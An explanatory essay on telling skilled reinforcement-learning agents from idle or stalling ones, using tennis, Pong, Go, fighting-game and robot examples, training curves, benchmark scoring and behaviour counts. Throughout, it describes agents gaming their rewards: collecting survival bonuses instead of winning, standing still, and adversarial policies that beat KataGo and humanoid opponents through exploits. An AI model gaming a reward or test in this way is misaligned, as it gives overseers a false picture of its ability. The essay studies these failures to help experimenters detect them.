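Competence at the intended goal means that the agent wins, finishes or scores more than the baselines do, by more than chance would explain. The agent does not have to play well. If it wins one game in ten against an opponent that random play never beats, it has reached this grade.

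These grades describe what an agent can do, which its usual play may not reveal. A Pong agent that holds back at 20–5 to collect its survival bonus might be able to win the last point. Shah and colleagues provisionally suggest counting an agent as capable of a task if it needs only a little further training to perform it, compared with learning from scratch. For the Pong agent, one could replace the survival bonus with a reward for points and see whether it starts winning much sooner than a new network does. The test has no fixed threshold for "much sooner", and an agent that has only learned to return the ball would also have a head start.

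The Riverraid agents show why survival time alone is not enough to grade an agent. Under the same reward, one agent stayed alive by steering around obstacles and passed checkpoints on the way, so it was competent at surviving and made some progress in the game. Another stayed alive because its plane had frozen at the start of the level, so it may not have learned to fly at all.

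## Passive play that wins

Some agents look passive and still win nearly all their games. Mohan (2025), in *Learning Tennis Strategy Through Curriculum-Based Dueling Double Deep Q-Networks*, describes one that plays simulated tennis. It blocks the ball back on 93 to 95 per cent of its returns of serve, and 60 to 63 per cent of its shots in rallies are defensive lobs. Mohan's rough figures for professional men are 20 to 30 per cent for blocked returns and 5 to 15 per cent for lobs.

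Yet this agent won 98.2 per cent of 500 matches against an opponent Mohan calls balanced. In tests of 50 matches each, it won every match against balanced and weaker opponents and 98 per cent against a slightly stronger one. Unlike the Atari agents that never serve, it plays every point. Whether it plays well depends on how the simulator turns shots into points.

### How the simulator decides a point

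The simulator decides the outcome of each shot by chance, without modelling the flight of the ball. The agent chooses among three serves, three returns or four rally shots, depending on the stage of the point, and each shot has a basic chance of winning the point, losing it or keeping it going. A lob, for instance, has a 6 per cent basic chance of winning the point and a 5 per cent chance of losing it. Fatigue, pressure and rally length adjust these chances, and the opponent's skill has a slight effect. Raising that skill from 0.50 (the balanced opponent) to 0.55 multiplies the agent's chance of winning the point with a shot by 0.975.

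The agent receives 1 for winning a point, −1 for losing one and 0.05 for each shot that keeps the rally going. Mohan encourages attacking play by adding 0.4 when an aggressive shot wins the point and reducing the penalty to −0.8 when it loses. The agent also receives bonuses in certain situations, such as 0.8 for winning a break point and 0.4 for winning a rally of more than six shots.

### The shots that win and the shots that pay

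Suppose the agent repeats one rally shot until the point ends. If each shot wins with probability *w* and loses with probability *l*, the agent wins the point with probability *w*/(*w* + *l*). For lobs this is 0.06/0.11, or 55 per cent.

The expected reward depends on the length of the rally as well. If winning pays *a* and losing pays *b*, the average reward per point is

(*wa* + *lb* + 0.05(1 − *w* − *l*)) / (*w* + *l*)

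This gives (0.06 − 0.05 + 0.0445)/0.11, or about 0.50, for lobs and (0.16 × 1.4 − 0.15 × 0.8 + 0.0345)/0.31, or about 0.45, for aggressive shots. The table compares all four shots with how often the agent plays each one.

| Rally shot | Wins at once | Loses at once | Points won if repeated | Reward per point | Agent's use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defensive lob | 6% | 5% | 55% | 0.50 | 60–63% |
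| Aggressive | 16% | 15% | 52% | 0.45 | 29–32% |
| Neutral | 9% | 7% | 56% | 0.39 | 6–8% |
| Net approach | 14% | 13% | 52% | 0.17 | 0.3–1% |

Neutral shots win the most points, but the agent seldom plays them and instead favors shots in order of their reward. A rally of lobs averages about eight shots before the final one, so about 0.40 of the 0.50 comes from the reward for keeping the ball in play.

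The reward for continued shots explains the agent's lobs better than Mohan's account does. Mohan attributes the agent's caution to a reward function that punishes lost points more heavily than it rewards won ones, but a win adds at least 1 and a loss never subtracts more than 1.

This calculation leaves out the adjustments to the odds, the discount factor and the situational bonuses, and a small change in the rewards can alter which type of shot earns the most. If the reward per continued shot were 0.04 instead of 0.05, aggressive shots would rank first. The bonus for long rallies, however, favors lobs, because about half of all-lob rallies last more than six shots, compared with about a tenth of all-aggressive ones.

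Discounting is a more serious problem for this explanation. An aggressive shot earns about 0.14 on average and a lob about 0.05, because attacking ends the point sooner and lets the next one begin. Mohan set γ to 0.99, which gives a horizon of around 100 shots, while matches last about 500. Over most of a match, a perfect learner with that discount factor should attack far more than this agent does. The agent's style suits maximising reward within a single point, but not its full training objective. Mohan also suggests that the rewards for defensive shots vary less, which makes their value easier for the network to learn. This may partly explain why the agent plays defensively.

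The agent loses very few points by playing cautiously. Always playing neutral shots would win only about two more rallies in a hundred than always lobbing. On the return, a block followed by lobs wins 55 per cent of points, the same as a neutral return followed by lobs, and an aggressive return wins 54 per cent. The agent is less cautious when serving. Between 88 and 92 per cent of its serves are flat and wide, and this serve wins the point immediately 42 per cent of the time, more than any other shot in the simulator.

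If the goal is to win matches, the lobs do little harm. Mohan also hoped for tactics that could be useful in coaching, but concedes that the lobs would fail against human opponents who adapt.

### How random play would do

All ten shots in the simulator win the point more often than they lose it. By the basic odds, a player choosing shots at random would win about 64 per cent of points on its own serve and 54 per cent on the opponent's. Against the balanced opponent, the trained agent won 65.0 and 52.6 per cent.

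Tennis scoring turns small advantages on each point into large ones over a match. With those chances on each point, the random player would win about 82 per cent of its service games, 59 per cent of the opponent's and roughly 99 per cent of best-of-three matches. Training may therefore contribute almost nothing to the agent's win rate of 98 to 100 per cent. The rally results also suggest this, because mixing the four rally shots in the agent's own proportions wins 53 per cent of rallies, the same as choosing among them at random.

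Mohan found a similar fault in an early version of the simulator, where random play won 65 per cent of points on serve, and rewrote the simulator to remove it. The fault appears to remain in the published odds. However, the agent's average reward was about zero at the start of training, when it was choosing at random, and these odds should have made it clearly positive. Running a random player through the same 500 matches would settle whether the fault remains. Until someone does, the agent, despite winning nearly every match, has not met the standard for competence at the intended goal, which is to do better than trivial baselines.

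### The same habits in agents that lost

In an earlier version of the project, the penalty for losing a point was 5 instead of 1. The agent trained this way blocked 87 per cent of its returns, and Mohan reports that its caution guaranteed losses. With a reward of 1 for winning, a point has a positive expected reward only if the agent wins more than five times in six. For a weaker player the expected reward is negative, and discounting shrinks a penalty that comes later, so the agent does better by prolonging the point, even with shots that will probably lose it.

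Mohan then reduced the penalty and added the bonuses for aggressive play and the reward for continued shots. According to the paper, these changes balanced the agent's choice of shots, but in the paper's tables the final agent blocks an even larger share of its returns than the losing one did.

Another losing agent used a simpler method, a standard deep Q-network, which estimates the value of each action with a single neural network. It lost 99 of 100 matches against the balanced opponent. Lobs made up 75.5 per cent of all its actions and 84 per cent of its rally shots, compared with 63 per cent of the final agent's rally shots. It blocked 1,240 of its 2,353 returns, or 53 per cent, compared with 95.2 per cent for the final agent. Mohan gives the losing agent's figure as 2.4 per cent and concludes that it almost never returned serve in a structured way, but that figure is a share of all its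 actions, not only its returns.

Both agents played defensively, one somewhat more than the other in rallies, yet one lost almost every match and the other won almost every match. Their shots can't explain the difference, because by the published odds any mixture of rally shots wins more than half of all rallies. But the losing agent played only about 51 points per match, and a 6–0, 6–0 defeat takes at least 48. If its matches were best-of-three, like the final agent's, it lost nearly every point.

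The losing agents therefore probably played in a version of the simulator with much less favorable odds. Blocks and lobs lost under one set of odds and won under another, so counting them shows an agent's style but very little about its skill.

### Winning by falling over

In Mohan's simulator, random play may do as well as the trained agent. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) did run trivial baselines in *Adversarial Policies*, and these failed. They used a game called You Shall Not Pass, in which two simulated humanoid robots start face to face. The runner wins if it reaches a finish line, and the blocker wins if the runner doesn't get there.

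Gleave and colleagues took a runner that had already learned the game against ordinary blockers and froze its policy. They then trained a new blocker against it, with a reward only at the end of each game. This blocker drops to the ground in a contorted position and never stands up. It looks much like a robot that has failed to learn to balance, but it wins 86 per cent of games, compared with 47 per cent for a normal blocker that stays on its feet and tries to get in the way.

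Lying on the ground is not enough to win. A blocker that exerts no force wins less than 1 per cent of games, and so does one that moves at random. The trained blocker must be doing something these two do not, even if a viewer can't see what it is.

Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's actual position from the runner and substituted a fixed one, typical of the start of a game. This handicapped the runner against a normal blocker, whose wins rose from 47 to 78 per cent. Against the collapsed blocker, however, the runner now won 99 per cent of games. The collapsed blocker had learned postures that disrupted the runner's policy, and it could make the runner fall over without touching it.

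In a sumo game from the same study, a player that falls loses immediately, so the trained adversary could not use this method. It knelt in the middle of the ring instead. One opponent fell over in 88 per cent of games while trying to tackle it. Against two others, the adversary won 62 and 45 per cent of games, fewer than normal opponents won.

These agents are good at winning only against particular opponents. When Gleave and colleagues trained the runner further against the collapsed blocker, the blocker's win rate fell from 87 per cent to about 10 per cent.

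In the board game Go, an agent can win by passing at the right moment. A player may pass instead of placing a stone, and the game ends when both players pass in turn. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary against KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary secured one corner of the board and left stones scattered through areas KataGo had otherwise surrounded. KataGo passed too early, and the adversary ended the game by passing too. Under the scoring rules KataGo was set to use, the scattered stones stopped those areas from counting for KataGo, so the adversary won with the points from its corner.

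The adversary won 99.9 per cent of games this way against KataGo without search, which plays its network's first choice of move without looking ahead. That version was still about as strong as a top-100 European player. Human amateurs beat the adversary, though, so the result is evidence of a weakness in KataGo more than of general ability at Go.

A computer-controlled opponent can have the same kind of weakness. Nguyen, Driessens and Soemers (2026), in *For How Long Should We Be Punching?*, trained agents on the fighting game Street Fighter II. One agent they examined closely kept repeating the same few actions, largely regardless of what was happening in the game. It won 83 per cent of games against the fighter it had trained against, but an average of 25 per cent against eleven others. Another agent, which made one decision per second, won all 100 games against its training opponent but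 an average of 10 per cent against the rest.

### Waiting for an opening

In a fighting game, doing nothing can also be good play against strong opponents. Oh, Rho and colleagues (2019), in *Creating Pro-Level AI for a Real-Time Fighting Game Using Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents for duels in Blade & Soul, an online martial arts game. Ten times a second, the agent can use an available skill or choose no-op. Most skills use points from a limited supply and take time to recharge, so a fighter that attacks too freely may have no escape left when it needs one. In recordings of human duels, players chose no-op more often than any skill.

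Oh and colleagues call a no-op active when the fighter has skills available and holds them back, and passive when it has nothing else to choose because it is stunned or has run out of points. They removed passive no-ops from the training data because these involved no decision. The resulting agent reached an 80 per cent win rate against the game's built-in opponent after 70,000 training steps, while an agent trained on all the data took 170,000.

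A high count of no-ops can come from a patient fighter or from one that keeps getting hit and spends much of the duel stunned. Counting only active no-ops, those chosen when the fighter could have acted, excludes the time spent stunned, but it still doesn't show whether waiting was a good choice.

Oh and colleagues produced three styles of play by changing the rewards. The aggressive agent received a penalty for every step of the duel and another for keeping its distance. The defensive agent had neither penalty, and its reward weighted preserving its own health more than reducing the opponent's. A balanced agent fell in between.

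| Agent | Average duel | Wins against a baseline agent | Wins–losses against professionals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggressive | 66.6 s | 59.5% | 11–1 |
| Balanced | 91.7 s | 63.8% | 5–7 |
| Defensive | 179.9 s | 63.2% | 5–5 |

A duel lasts at most 180 seconds, so almost all of the defensive agent's duels must have run to the limit or very close to it. It still beat the baseline agent, which had trained in the ordinary way against earlier versions of itself, more often than the aggressive agent did, and it was competitive against professionals. Game length alone would make it look like an agent that only stalls. The results against professionals come from only ten to twelve games per style. The aggressive agent may also have done well in those games partly because its opponents were human, since players said afterwards that they needed breaks between exchanges and that it gave them none.

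Lasting three minutes takes skill in this game, because an opponent can attack a fighter that stands still. According to the player-written Blade & Soul Wiki, the fighter who has dealt more damage wins when time runs out. If the training simulator used the same rule, the defensive agent had to land attacks as well as avoid them to win that way.

The wiki describes stalling as a standard strategy, in which the player keeps out of reach until an aggressive opponent makes a mistake or runs out of energy, and then attacks. It works badly against an opponent who heals during the lulls, because a player who stalls for too long is unlikely to have dealt enough damage by the end. Holding back is good play when it makes the next attack more likely to succeed. A fighter that never makes that attack is idle, even if it chooses no-op as often as one that is stalling.

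## What training curves show and hide

In Blade & Soul, the defensive agent's duels nearly always ran to the time limit, and it still won most of them against the baseline agent. On a plot of game length, it would look much the same as an agent that only runs away. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to read the curves for episode length, the return the agent trains on, and the game's own score together.

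### Three curves from one game

Take an invented version of Pong in which the agent receives 0.01 for every step, 1 for each point it wins and −1 for each point it loses. Three training runs produce these typical games:

| Invented run | Steps | Result | Survival bonuses | Logged return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | Loses by 21 | 10 | −11 |
| B | 9,000 | Loses by 21 | 90 | +69 |
| C | 3,000 | Wins by 5 | 30 | +35 |

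Run B has the highest return, although its agent loses every point. Even a perfect 21–0 win in 3,000 steps would earn a return of only 51, so an experimenter who automatically saves the policy with the highest return would keep a losing one. The score is also misleading, since it makes A and B look equally bad. B's agent has probably learned to return the ball, because the ball keeps coming and its games last nine times as long as A's.

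This reward has only two parts, so an experimenter can recover the score from the return by subtracting 0.01 per step. For run B, that gives 69 − 90 = −21. If a reward has a dozen parts, the experimenter has to log each one separately.

Training software usually logs the plain sum of rewards, while most algorithms train on a discounted sum. Suppose the discount factor γ is 0.99, run C wins 21–16, and the points in each game are evenly spaced. The discounted returns from the first step are then about −0.63 for A, 0.99 for B and 1.11 for C, so the winner comes narrowly first. Bonuses thousands of steps away add almost nothing to the discounted return but count in full in the logged sum. A curve that ranks a staller above a winner therefore doesn't prove that the training objective does the same.

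### Longer games with the same score

If Pong games get longer while the agent keeps losing 0–21, the agent may be learning to prolong rallies but not to win them. It may also be making progress toward winning, since it has to return the ball before it can score, and the score can't improve until it wins its first point.

When an agent trains against copies of itself, a flat score does not show whether it is learning, because both sides improve together. Longer games can also come from a software fault, as when very long rallies in the curiosity experiments broke the emulator.

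Some benchmarks give credit for lasting longer. *VS-BENCH* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested fifteen vision-language models, which take in images as well as text, on ten two-player games. In Pong, each model played ten games against the built-in opponent, and the first side to three points won. Many models never scored a point, so points alone could not separate them. Xu and colleagues therefore based 90 per cent of the result on points and 10 per cent on steps survived. They scaled the result so that random play gets 0 and a trained Pong agent gets 100. Random play lasts 147 steps on average and wins no points, while the trained agent wins all three points in 398 steps.

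On this scale, one point in ten games adds 3 to a model's result. A model that lasted 398 steps without scoring would get 10, more than the 8.6 of OpenAI's o3, which won two points in its ten games. Human players averaged 66.5.

The spread between games can show whether a model scored at all. The *VS-Bench* project page (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) lists a result of 2.9 with a spread of 2.5 for ByteDance's Doubao 1.5 Thinking Pro. A point in one game would have added 30 to that game's result and raised the spread to about 9. The model must therefore have scored no points, and its 2.9 must have come entirely from losing more slowly than random play.

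That is still some evidence of skill, since a gap this large is unlikely to be chance. The small weight on survival also prevents the mistake in the invented example, because a model that wins every game 3–0 gets at least 90 if it lasts as long as random play. The published results cover only models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't show how well current models play.

### Games that always reach the limit

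An episode-length curve that rises to the time limit and stays there can come from an agent that does nothing or from one that plays too well to lose. *Agent-Driven Autonomous Reinforcement Learning Research* (Khandelwal and Gupta, 2026) describes a project that produced both kinds of agent. A human set the general direction, and Anthropic's model Claude ran more than 70 experiments on a simulated four-legged robot that had to cross rough ground at a commanded speed.

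Claude compared two training methods on the same type of terrain. Robots trained with either method usually lasted the whole episode, but those trained with one method walked, while those trained with the other stood still.

| Measure | Walking robot | Standing robot |
|---|---|---|
| Mean reward | 65.6 | 3.1 |
| Terrain level reached | 5.87 | 0.0 |
| Velocity error | Below 0.3 | Above 1.4 |

The terrain level and the velocity error immediately show which robot is idle. The reward does too, but it is less reliable. In a later pair of runs, the robot with the higher reward (174.1 against 153.4) followed commands slightly worse, with an error of 0.282 against 0.263.

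Claude had raised the weights on the two rewards for following commands from 7 and 3.5 to 8 and 4. If nearly all the reward came from those two terms, the new weights would raise it from 153.4 to about 175 without any change in behaviour. Khandelwal and Gupta therefore compare runs by velocity error, which doesn't depend on the weights.

By that measure, their best robot had an error of 0.263, and it reached the time limit in 97 per cent of episodes. The best policy and the idle one therefore both had nearly perfect survival. Khandelwal and Gupta stress that the standing robot's failure concerns one project's version of one training method.

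### Returns that settle at zero

The training curve of a Tennis agent that stops serving climbs from about −24 to 0 and stays there. If the agent never serves, its average is exactly 0 every time. An agent that wins as many points as it loses also averages 0, but its scores vary from game to game. If it receives 1 for a win and −1 for a loss and wins half its games, its average over 100 games will typically be about 0.1 above or below 0.

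A training curve that rises to zero from below suggests that the agent has learned to avoid penalties, while one that has been at zero since the start of training suggests that the agent hasn't found any reward yet, perhaps because the reward is rare.

Sometimes a score of zero is the best an agent can get. *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning* (Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2017) describes a small grid with two goals, which give rewards of 50 and 20. Each move gives a reward of -1, standing still gives 0, and an episode lasts three steps. An agent that starts too far from both goals to reach either in time should stand still, and agents given the remaining time as an input learned to do so.

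In another of their examples, the agent starts in a safe place and can jump into a trap at any time. The jump earns 1, but the agent loses 1 for every later step in the trap, so it should jump on the last step. If it can't see the clock and the episode is more than a few steps long, the best it can do is never jump. Its return is then 0 and every episode reaches the limit, just as in Tennis. Showing the agent the clock fixes this, because it can then wait for the last step and earn 1.

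### Games that lengthen and then shorten

If an agent learns first to survive and then to win, the length of its games should rise and then fall. In Pong, the scoring rules alone can produce the same curve. A 0–21 loss and a 21–0 win both last 21 points, but a 21–20 win lasts 41. If every rally lasts 50 steps, a game grows from 1,050 steps to 2,050 as the agent catches up with its opponent, then shrinks back to 1,050 as it pulls ahead. Dividing the length of each game by the number of points played removes this effect.

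The Pong agents that Muszyński and colleagues trained on different rewards suggest that a hump can remain after that division. The agent that won the most points had longer rallies than random play but shorter ones than the agent rewarded for keeping the ball in play. These were different agents, so the comparison doesn't show that a single agent passes through all three stages during training. The Slay the Spire 2 agent's fights became shorter as it won more of them, but only after its developer had changed the reward.

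Games can also get shorter because the agent has forgotten how to play, or because a penalty for each step has taught it to lose quickly. The score distinguishes these cases from real progress because it rises as games get shorter only if the agent is learning to win.

### How a time limit bends the curve

A time limit can itself cause a plateau near the limit, which may look like an agent that has settled for survival. Suppose a robot receives 1 for every step it stays upright, episodes last 1,000 steps and the discount factor γ is 0.99. Staying upright is worth almost 100 at the start, about 9.6 with ten steps left and 1 on the last step. If the robot can't observe how much time is left and the algorithm treats the time limit as the end of the game, the same posture gets all these values during training, and the algorithm learns something like their average.

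This confusion grows as the robot improves. At first, the robot falls long before the limit, so the limit hardly affects its training. Once it is skilled, it reaches the limit in most episodes.

Pardo and colleagues tested this on 19 simulated control tasks with PPO, a widely used policy gradient method. They trained one version that could see the remaining time and one that couldn't, ten times each per task. In tasks such as Humanoid, the two versions did equally well at first, but then the one that couldn't see the time levelled off.

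With γ at 1, the value in the robot example would range from 1,000 down to 1, so the confusion would be worse. The agent without a clock often became drastically unstable. On Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, that agent learned to stay in place and collect the survival bonus.

Seeing the clock also led the Hopper agent to throw itself forward just before the time limit, which gained it some extra distance. It would have fallen straight afterwards, so its high return is a poor measure of how well it could keep hopping.

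If a robot should keep going indefinitely, Pardo and colleagues recommend treating the time limit as a truncation. A Hopper agent trained this way, on episodes of a few hundred steps, learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. Its training curve could not have shown this, because an agent that would have fallen one step after the limit would have had the same episode length.

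Time limits also distort game scores. In easy Atari games such as Atlantis and Enduro, trained agents never die. Toromanoff and colleagues point out that the agents' scores are therefore roughly proportional to the time allowed, so a score after 30 minutes is about six times the score after five. On Atlantis and Video Pinball, several well-known agents have almost the same score because they all reach the time limit, and the small differences between them don't show which agent is better.

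Rainbow, an agent that combines several improvements to deep Q-networks, was evaluated under three time limits. Its scores were measured on a scale where random play is 0 per cent and the human world record is 100 per cent.

| Time allowed | Average across games | Games above the human record |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 14.9% | 0 |
| 30 minutes | 17.1% | 1 |
| No limit | 24.5% | 3 |

Removing the limit also revealed that the emulator could get stuck in BattleZone and, less often, in Yar's Revenge. Once it was stuck, even 20 hours of random actions brought no reward and did not end the game. On a plot of episode length, this would look like perfect survival.

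Toromanoff and colleagues recommend ending an episode after five minutes without reward, and otherwise letting it run for up to 100 hours. This rule stops a frozen game from ruining a whole training run and lets skilled agents keep playing. It doesn't give a Tennis agent a reason to serve, but it makes idle play easier to spot, because many episodes will end after exactly 18,000 frames without a point.

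If the reward includes a survival bonus, the bonus will keep resetting the rule's timer, so the timer should depend on the game's own points. The rule would cut off StarCraft II games in which the only reward comes at the end, up to 30 minutes after the start.

If a study ends each training episode when the agent loses its first life but tests the agent on full games, the training curve shows how long one life lasts. Experimenters can't compare that curve directly with the test results.

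### Averages that match no run

Suppose an experimenter trains ten tennis agents. Five never serve and score 0, and the other five win by 20 points. The average of 10 suggests a fairly good player, but none of the ten agents plays at that level. Published curves often have a shaded band of one standard error around the average. Here that band would run from about 6.7 to 13.3 and contain none of the runs. The original R2D2's middling average in Tennis may hide a similar split.

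The interquartile mean can hide idle runs completely. If five of twenty runs score 0 and fifteen score 20, dropping the top and bottom quarters leaves ten runs that all score 20. The resulting mean is a useful summary of what a method usually achieves, but it doesn't show that a quarter of the runs never learned to play.

Pardo and colleagues show that different runs of one method can settle on different strategies. In one of their tasks, a car is in a queue nine places from an exit. On each step the agent can stay in the queue, which moves it forward half the time, or overtake, which works 80 per cent of the time but has a 10 per cent chance of ending the episode in a crash. Agents that couldn't see the remaining time learned different mixtures of waiting and overtaking, depending on the random seed. Averaging the runs would suggest a moderately cautious driver, regardless of how each agent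 behaved.

Repeating an experiment reveals such a split only if the repeats use different seeds. Khandelwal and Gupta count several repeats of their best run as strong evidence that the result is stable. But at least one repeat matched the original's reward and velocity error to the last reported digit, which suggests that it used the same seed. If so, that repeat confirms that the software is reproducible, but not that other seeds would do as well.

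An average can also hide a split within a single run. If 80 per cent of games end after 1,000 steps and 20 per cent stall until they reach a limit of 10,000, the average length is 2,800 steps, although no game is close to that length. Plotting each run separately, with a histogram of its episode lengths, shows splits both between runs and within them.

### Scoring that gives nothing for survival

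A benchmark can also stop survival from earning any credit. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduces a set of turn-based puzzle games without instructions, in which the player has to work out the goal as well as how to reach it. Nothing moves on until the player acts, and every action counts. If a typical successful human needs *h* actions to complete a level and the agent needs *a*, the agent's score for the level is

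(*h*/*a*)²

An agent that takes 100 actions where a human needs 10 scores 1 per cent, and a level it doesn't finish scores 0. To save money, the foundation stops an agent once it has used five times the human number of actions on a level. This hardly affects the results, since an agent that finished on the last permitted action would score only 4 per cent.

An agent can gain a little by beating the human figure. The foundation states a maximum of 115 per cent per level, but its printed formula caps the ratio at 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow 132 per cent. *VISTA* (2026), which uses the official scoring program to evaluate models, applies the cap after squaring, which matches the stated maximum.

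Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the first is worth one fifteenth of the total and the last five fifteenths. This weighting also limits the reward for luck, since random play can pass a first level. In one of the games, it does so once in 355 attempts.

The overall score can still hide where an agent got stuck. An agent that completes the first three of five levels at human speed and then wanders around the fourth scores 6/15, or 40 per cent. An agent that completes all five levels with about 1.58 times as many actions as a human also scores about 40 per cent. The scores for individual levels distinguish the two. *VISTA* also reports the total number of actions, to separate runs with the same score. Neither measure counts the time a model spends thinking between actions.

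When the benchmark came out in March 2026, the best leading model scored 0.5 per cent. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100 per cent, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.1 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.7. An agent that stalled on more than a few levels could not score this high, because every unfinished level counts as 0. Several other models released that autumn scored below 6 per cent.

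The software that connects a model to the game can also greatly affect its score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent with the standard software and 99.9 per cent with an alternative, though at different settings for reasoning effort. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, the standard version carries forward only the notes a model selects, while the alternative preserves its earlier reasoning. A model that has no record of what it has already tried may repeat useless actions, and its low score would then look like a failure to understand the game.

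## What replays and behaviour counts can establish

An agent with a low score may have repeated useless actions, waited for an opening that never came, or tried to score and failed. A recording of its play often shows which of these happened, as long as nobody chose the recording because of its result.

### Choosing which games to watch

The experimenter should first freeze the policy, so that the agent stops learning, and have it choose actions the way it will in the final tests, because an agent that still explores may serve in Tennis by accident. *The Arcade Learning Environment* (Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues, 2012) introduced the standard software for training agents on Atari games. It gave each agent 5,000 training episodes and then 500 test episodes without learning, which is too many to watch.

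The experimenter should first watch replays of randomly chosen games, because they show how the agent usually plays. If the agent stalls in 20 per cent of its games, a random sample of ten will contain no stalling about 11 per cent of the time. If it stalls in 5 per cent, the experimenter needs 59 games for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it stall at least once. The longest game, where stalling is most likely to show, and a game of median length are also worth watching.

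The best-scoring game shows what the agent can do, but not how often. If an agent wins 2 per cent of its games, it has about an 87 per cent chance of winning at least one in 100, and anyone who sees only that win will think the agent plays well. Toromanoff and colleagues object to similar selection in published scores, which often come from the best policy found during training. They instead average the scores from 100 consecutive training episodes.

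Recordings should also come from several checkpoints, which are copies of the policy saved during training. These recordings can show whether a tennis agent stopped serving or never served. They should cover several random seeds too, since the agent may learn to play in one run and to sit still in another.

Ten recordings of an agent may all show the same game. *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment* (Machado, Bellemare and colleagues, 2017) points out that the original Atari software had no randomness, so the same actions always produced the same game. An agent could score well by memorising a sequence of actions.

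### Counting what the agent does

Watching replays is slow, and two viewers may disagree about what they saw. Behaviour counts are quicker and easier to compare, but any count that flags an idle agent can also flag a good one.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Idle agent it picks out | Skilled agent with a similar result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of no-ops | No-ops divided by all choices | Tennis agent that presses nothing | Blade & Soul fighter waiting for an opening |
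| Steps since the last score | Steps since the agent last gained a point | Pitfall agent that stays out of danger | StarCraft II player building an army |
| Scoring attempts per minute | Actions that could lead directly to a point, per minute of play | Pong agent that only makes safe returns | Blocker that wins You Shall Not Pass from the floor |
| Repeated cycles | Share of steps that repeat an earlier situation and action | Pong agent in an endless, identical rally | Pong agent that wins every point with the same shot |
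| Variety of situations | Different situations per 1,000 steps | Humanoid robot standing still | One-legged robot hopping steadily, if position is ignored |
| Response to the situation | Difference in action frequencies between situations | Pong agent that holds its paddle at the bottom | Freeway player who holds the joystick up to cross the road |

The share of no-ops should leave out moments when the agent could not act, as Oh and colleagues did for stunned fighters. This share also misses other actions that have no effect, such as playing useless cards in Slay the Spire 2. In an Atari game, an experimenter can find such actions by saving the emulator's state, trying the agent's action and a no-op from that state, and comparing the results. Bellemare and colleagues used a similar comparison to speed up a search, since in most games some of the 18 actions sometimes have the same effect.

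What counts as a scoring attempt depends on the game. In Tennis it might be a serve, and in Pong it might be a return that sends the ball well away from the opponent's paddle. Counting such returns requires the positions of the ball and paddles, which *OCAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2023) extracts from the console's 128 bytes of memory. Its method reached 94 per cent in Pong and 99 per cent in Tennis on a measure that penalises missed and spurious objects.

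Recent papers on language-model agents define a loop in different ways. *DeLoop* (2026) counts a step as looping if the agent repeats an earlier tool call with identical arguments and gets the same result. *OdysseyArena* (2026) counts only immediate repeats that make no progress, so it would not count an agent that keeps switching a light on and off. *LLM-WikiRace Benchmark* (2026), in which models try to reach a given Wikipedia page by following links, counts any return to an earlier page. Because that includes sensibly backing out of a dead end, the benchmark also measures how often a model that looped still reached its target. In the hard games, nearly all models looped more than 80 per cent of the time and succeeded less than 25 per cent of the time.

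In Pong, the result depends on what counts as the same situation. If the description of the situation includes the score, an agent that wins every point with the same shot no longer counts as repeating itself, while an endless rally still does. Including the score doesn't work for the boat in CoastRunners, because its score rises with every lap of the lagoon, so the experimenter should record progress around the course instead.

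In *Probing an Embodied LLM* (2026), agents whose trials contained loops more often tended to succeed less often (a correlation of −0.69). But an agent may loop because it is already lost, so the correlation doesn't show that stopping the loops would help.

A player can also appear to stall while trying to move. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026) tested twelve language models on xiangqi, or Chinese chess. In one version, the models could look up the past moves but not the board. Rejected moves made up 33.3 per cent of their calls in failed trials and 6.7 per cent in successful ones. The share was already 29.1 per cent in the first quarter of the failed trials, so the models had lost track of the position early. A count of calls that left the board unchanged would not distinguish these attempts from deliberate waiting.

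High variety doesn't prove that an agent is playing either. In the maze with a television, an agent that kept changing channels would keep seeing new pictures without getting closer to the goal.

To measure an agent's response to the situation, the experimenter can sort the steps into groups and compare the action frequencies. If *p*(*a*) is the frequency of action *a* when the ball is above the paddle and *q*(*a*) its frequency when the ball is below, the difference is

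½ Σ |*p*(*a*) − *q*(*a*)|

where the sum runs over all actions. Suppose an agent moves up 70 per cent of the time and down 10 per cent when the ball is above, does the reverse when it is below, and otherwise does nothing. The difference is ½(0.6 + 0.6) = 0.6. An agent that always holds its paddle down scores 0. But a memorised sequence that happens to work would also move the paddle up whenever the ball was high, and could score 0.6 as well. Only changing the game can separate the two.

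Even accurate behaviour counts describe an agent's style better than its skill. Mohan's two tennis agents both played defensively, but one won nearly all its matches and the other lost nearly all of them.

### Comparing with players that have no skill

A count or score is more informative when compared with a trivial baseline. Bellemare and colleagues used three baselines. The first picks a random action on every frame. The second repeats a single action for the whole game, and they report the result for the best action in each game. The third repeats a single action 95 per cent of the time and otherwise acts at random. The table compares these baselines with the best of five learning agents in each game, averaged over 30 training runs.

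| Game | Random | One action | One action, 5% random | Best learning agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 0.0 | 21.0 | 22.5 | 19.1 |
| Centipede | 2,805 | 16,527 | 8,937 | 8,804 |
| Road Runner | 36 | 900 | 858 | 68 |
| Asteroids | 1,527 | 140 | 540 | 907 |
| Tennis | −24.0 | 0.0 | −0.3 | −0.1 |
| Pong | −20.9 | −21.0 | −20.8 | −19.0 |

In Freeway, the player guides a chicken across a busy road. Random play never gets across, presumably because its steps forward and back cancel out. Repeating one action scores 21, so a score of 19.1 need not reflect learning, even though it is far above random play. A planning program that tested moves on a perfect copy of the game averaged 0.4. It searched at most 300 frames ahead, probably too few to reach the reward for a crossing.

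The learning agents beat all the baselines in 40 of 55 games. In Tennis, Double Dunk and Journey Escape, pressing nothing did best. These agents date from 2012 and later ones are far better, but running the baselines takes almost no compute, and people can still use them to find the same mistakes.

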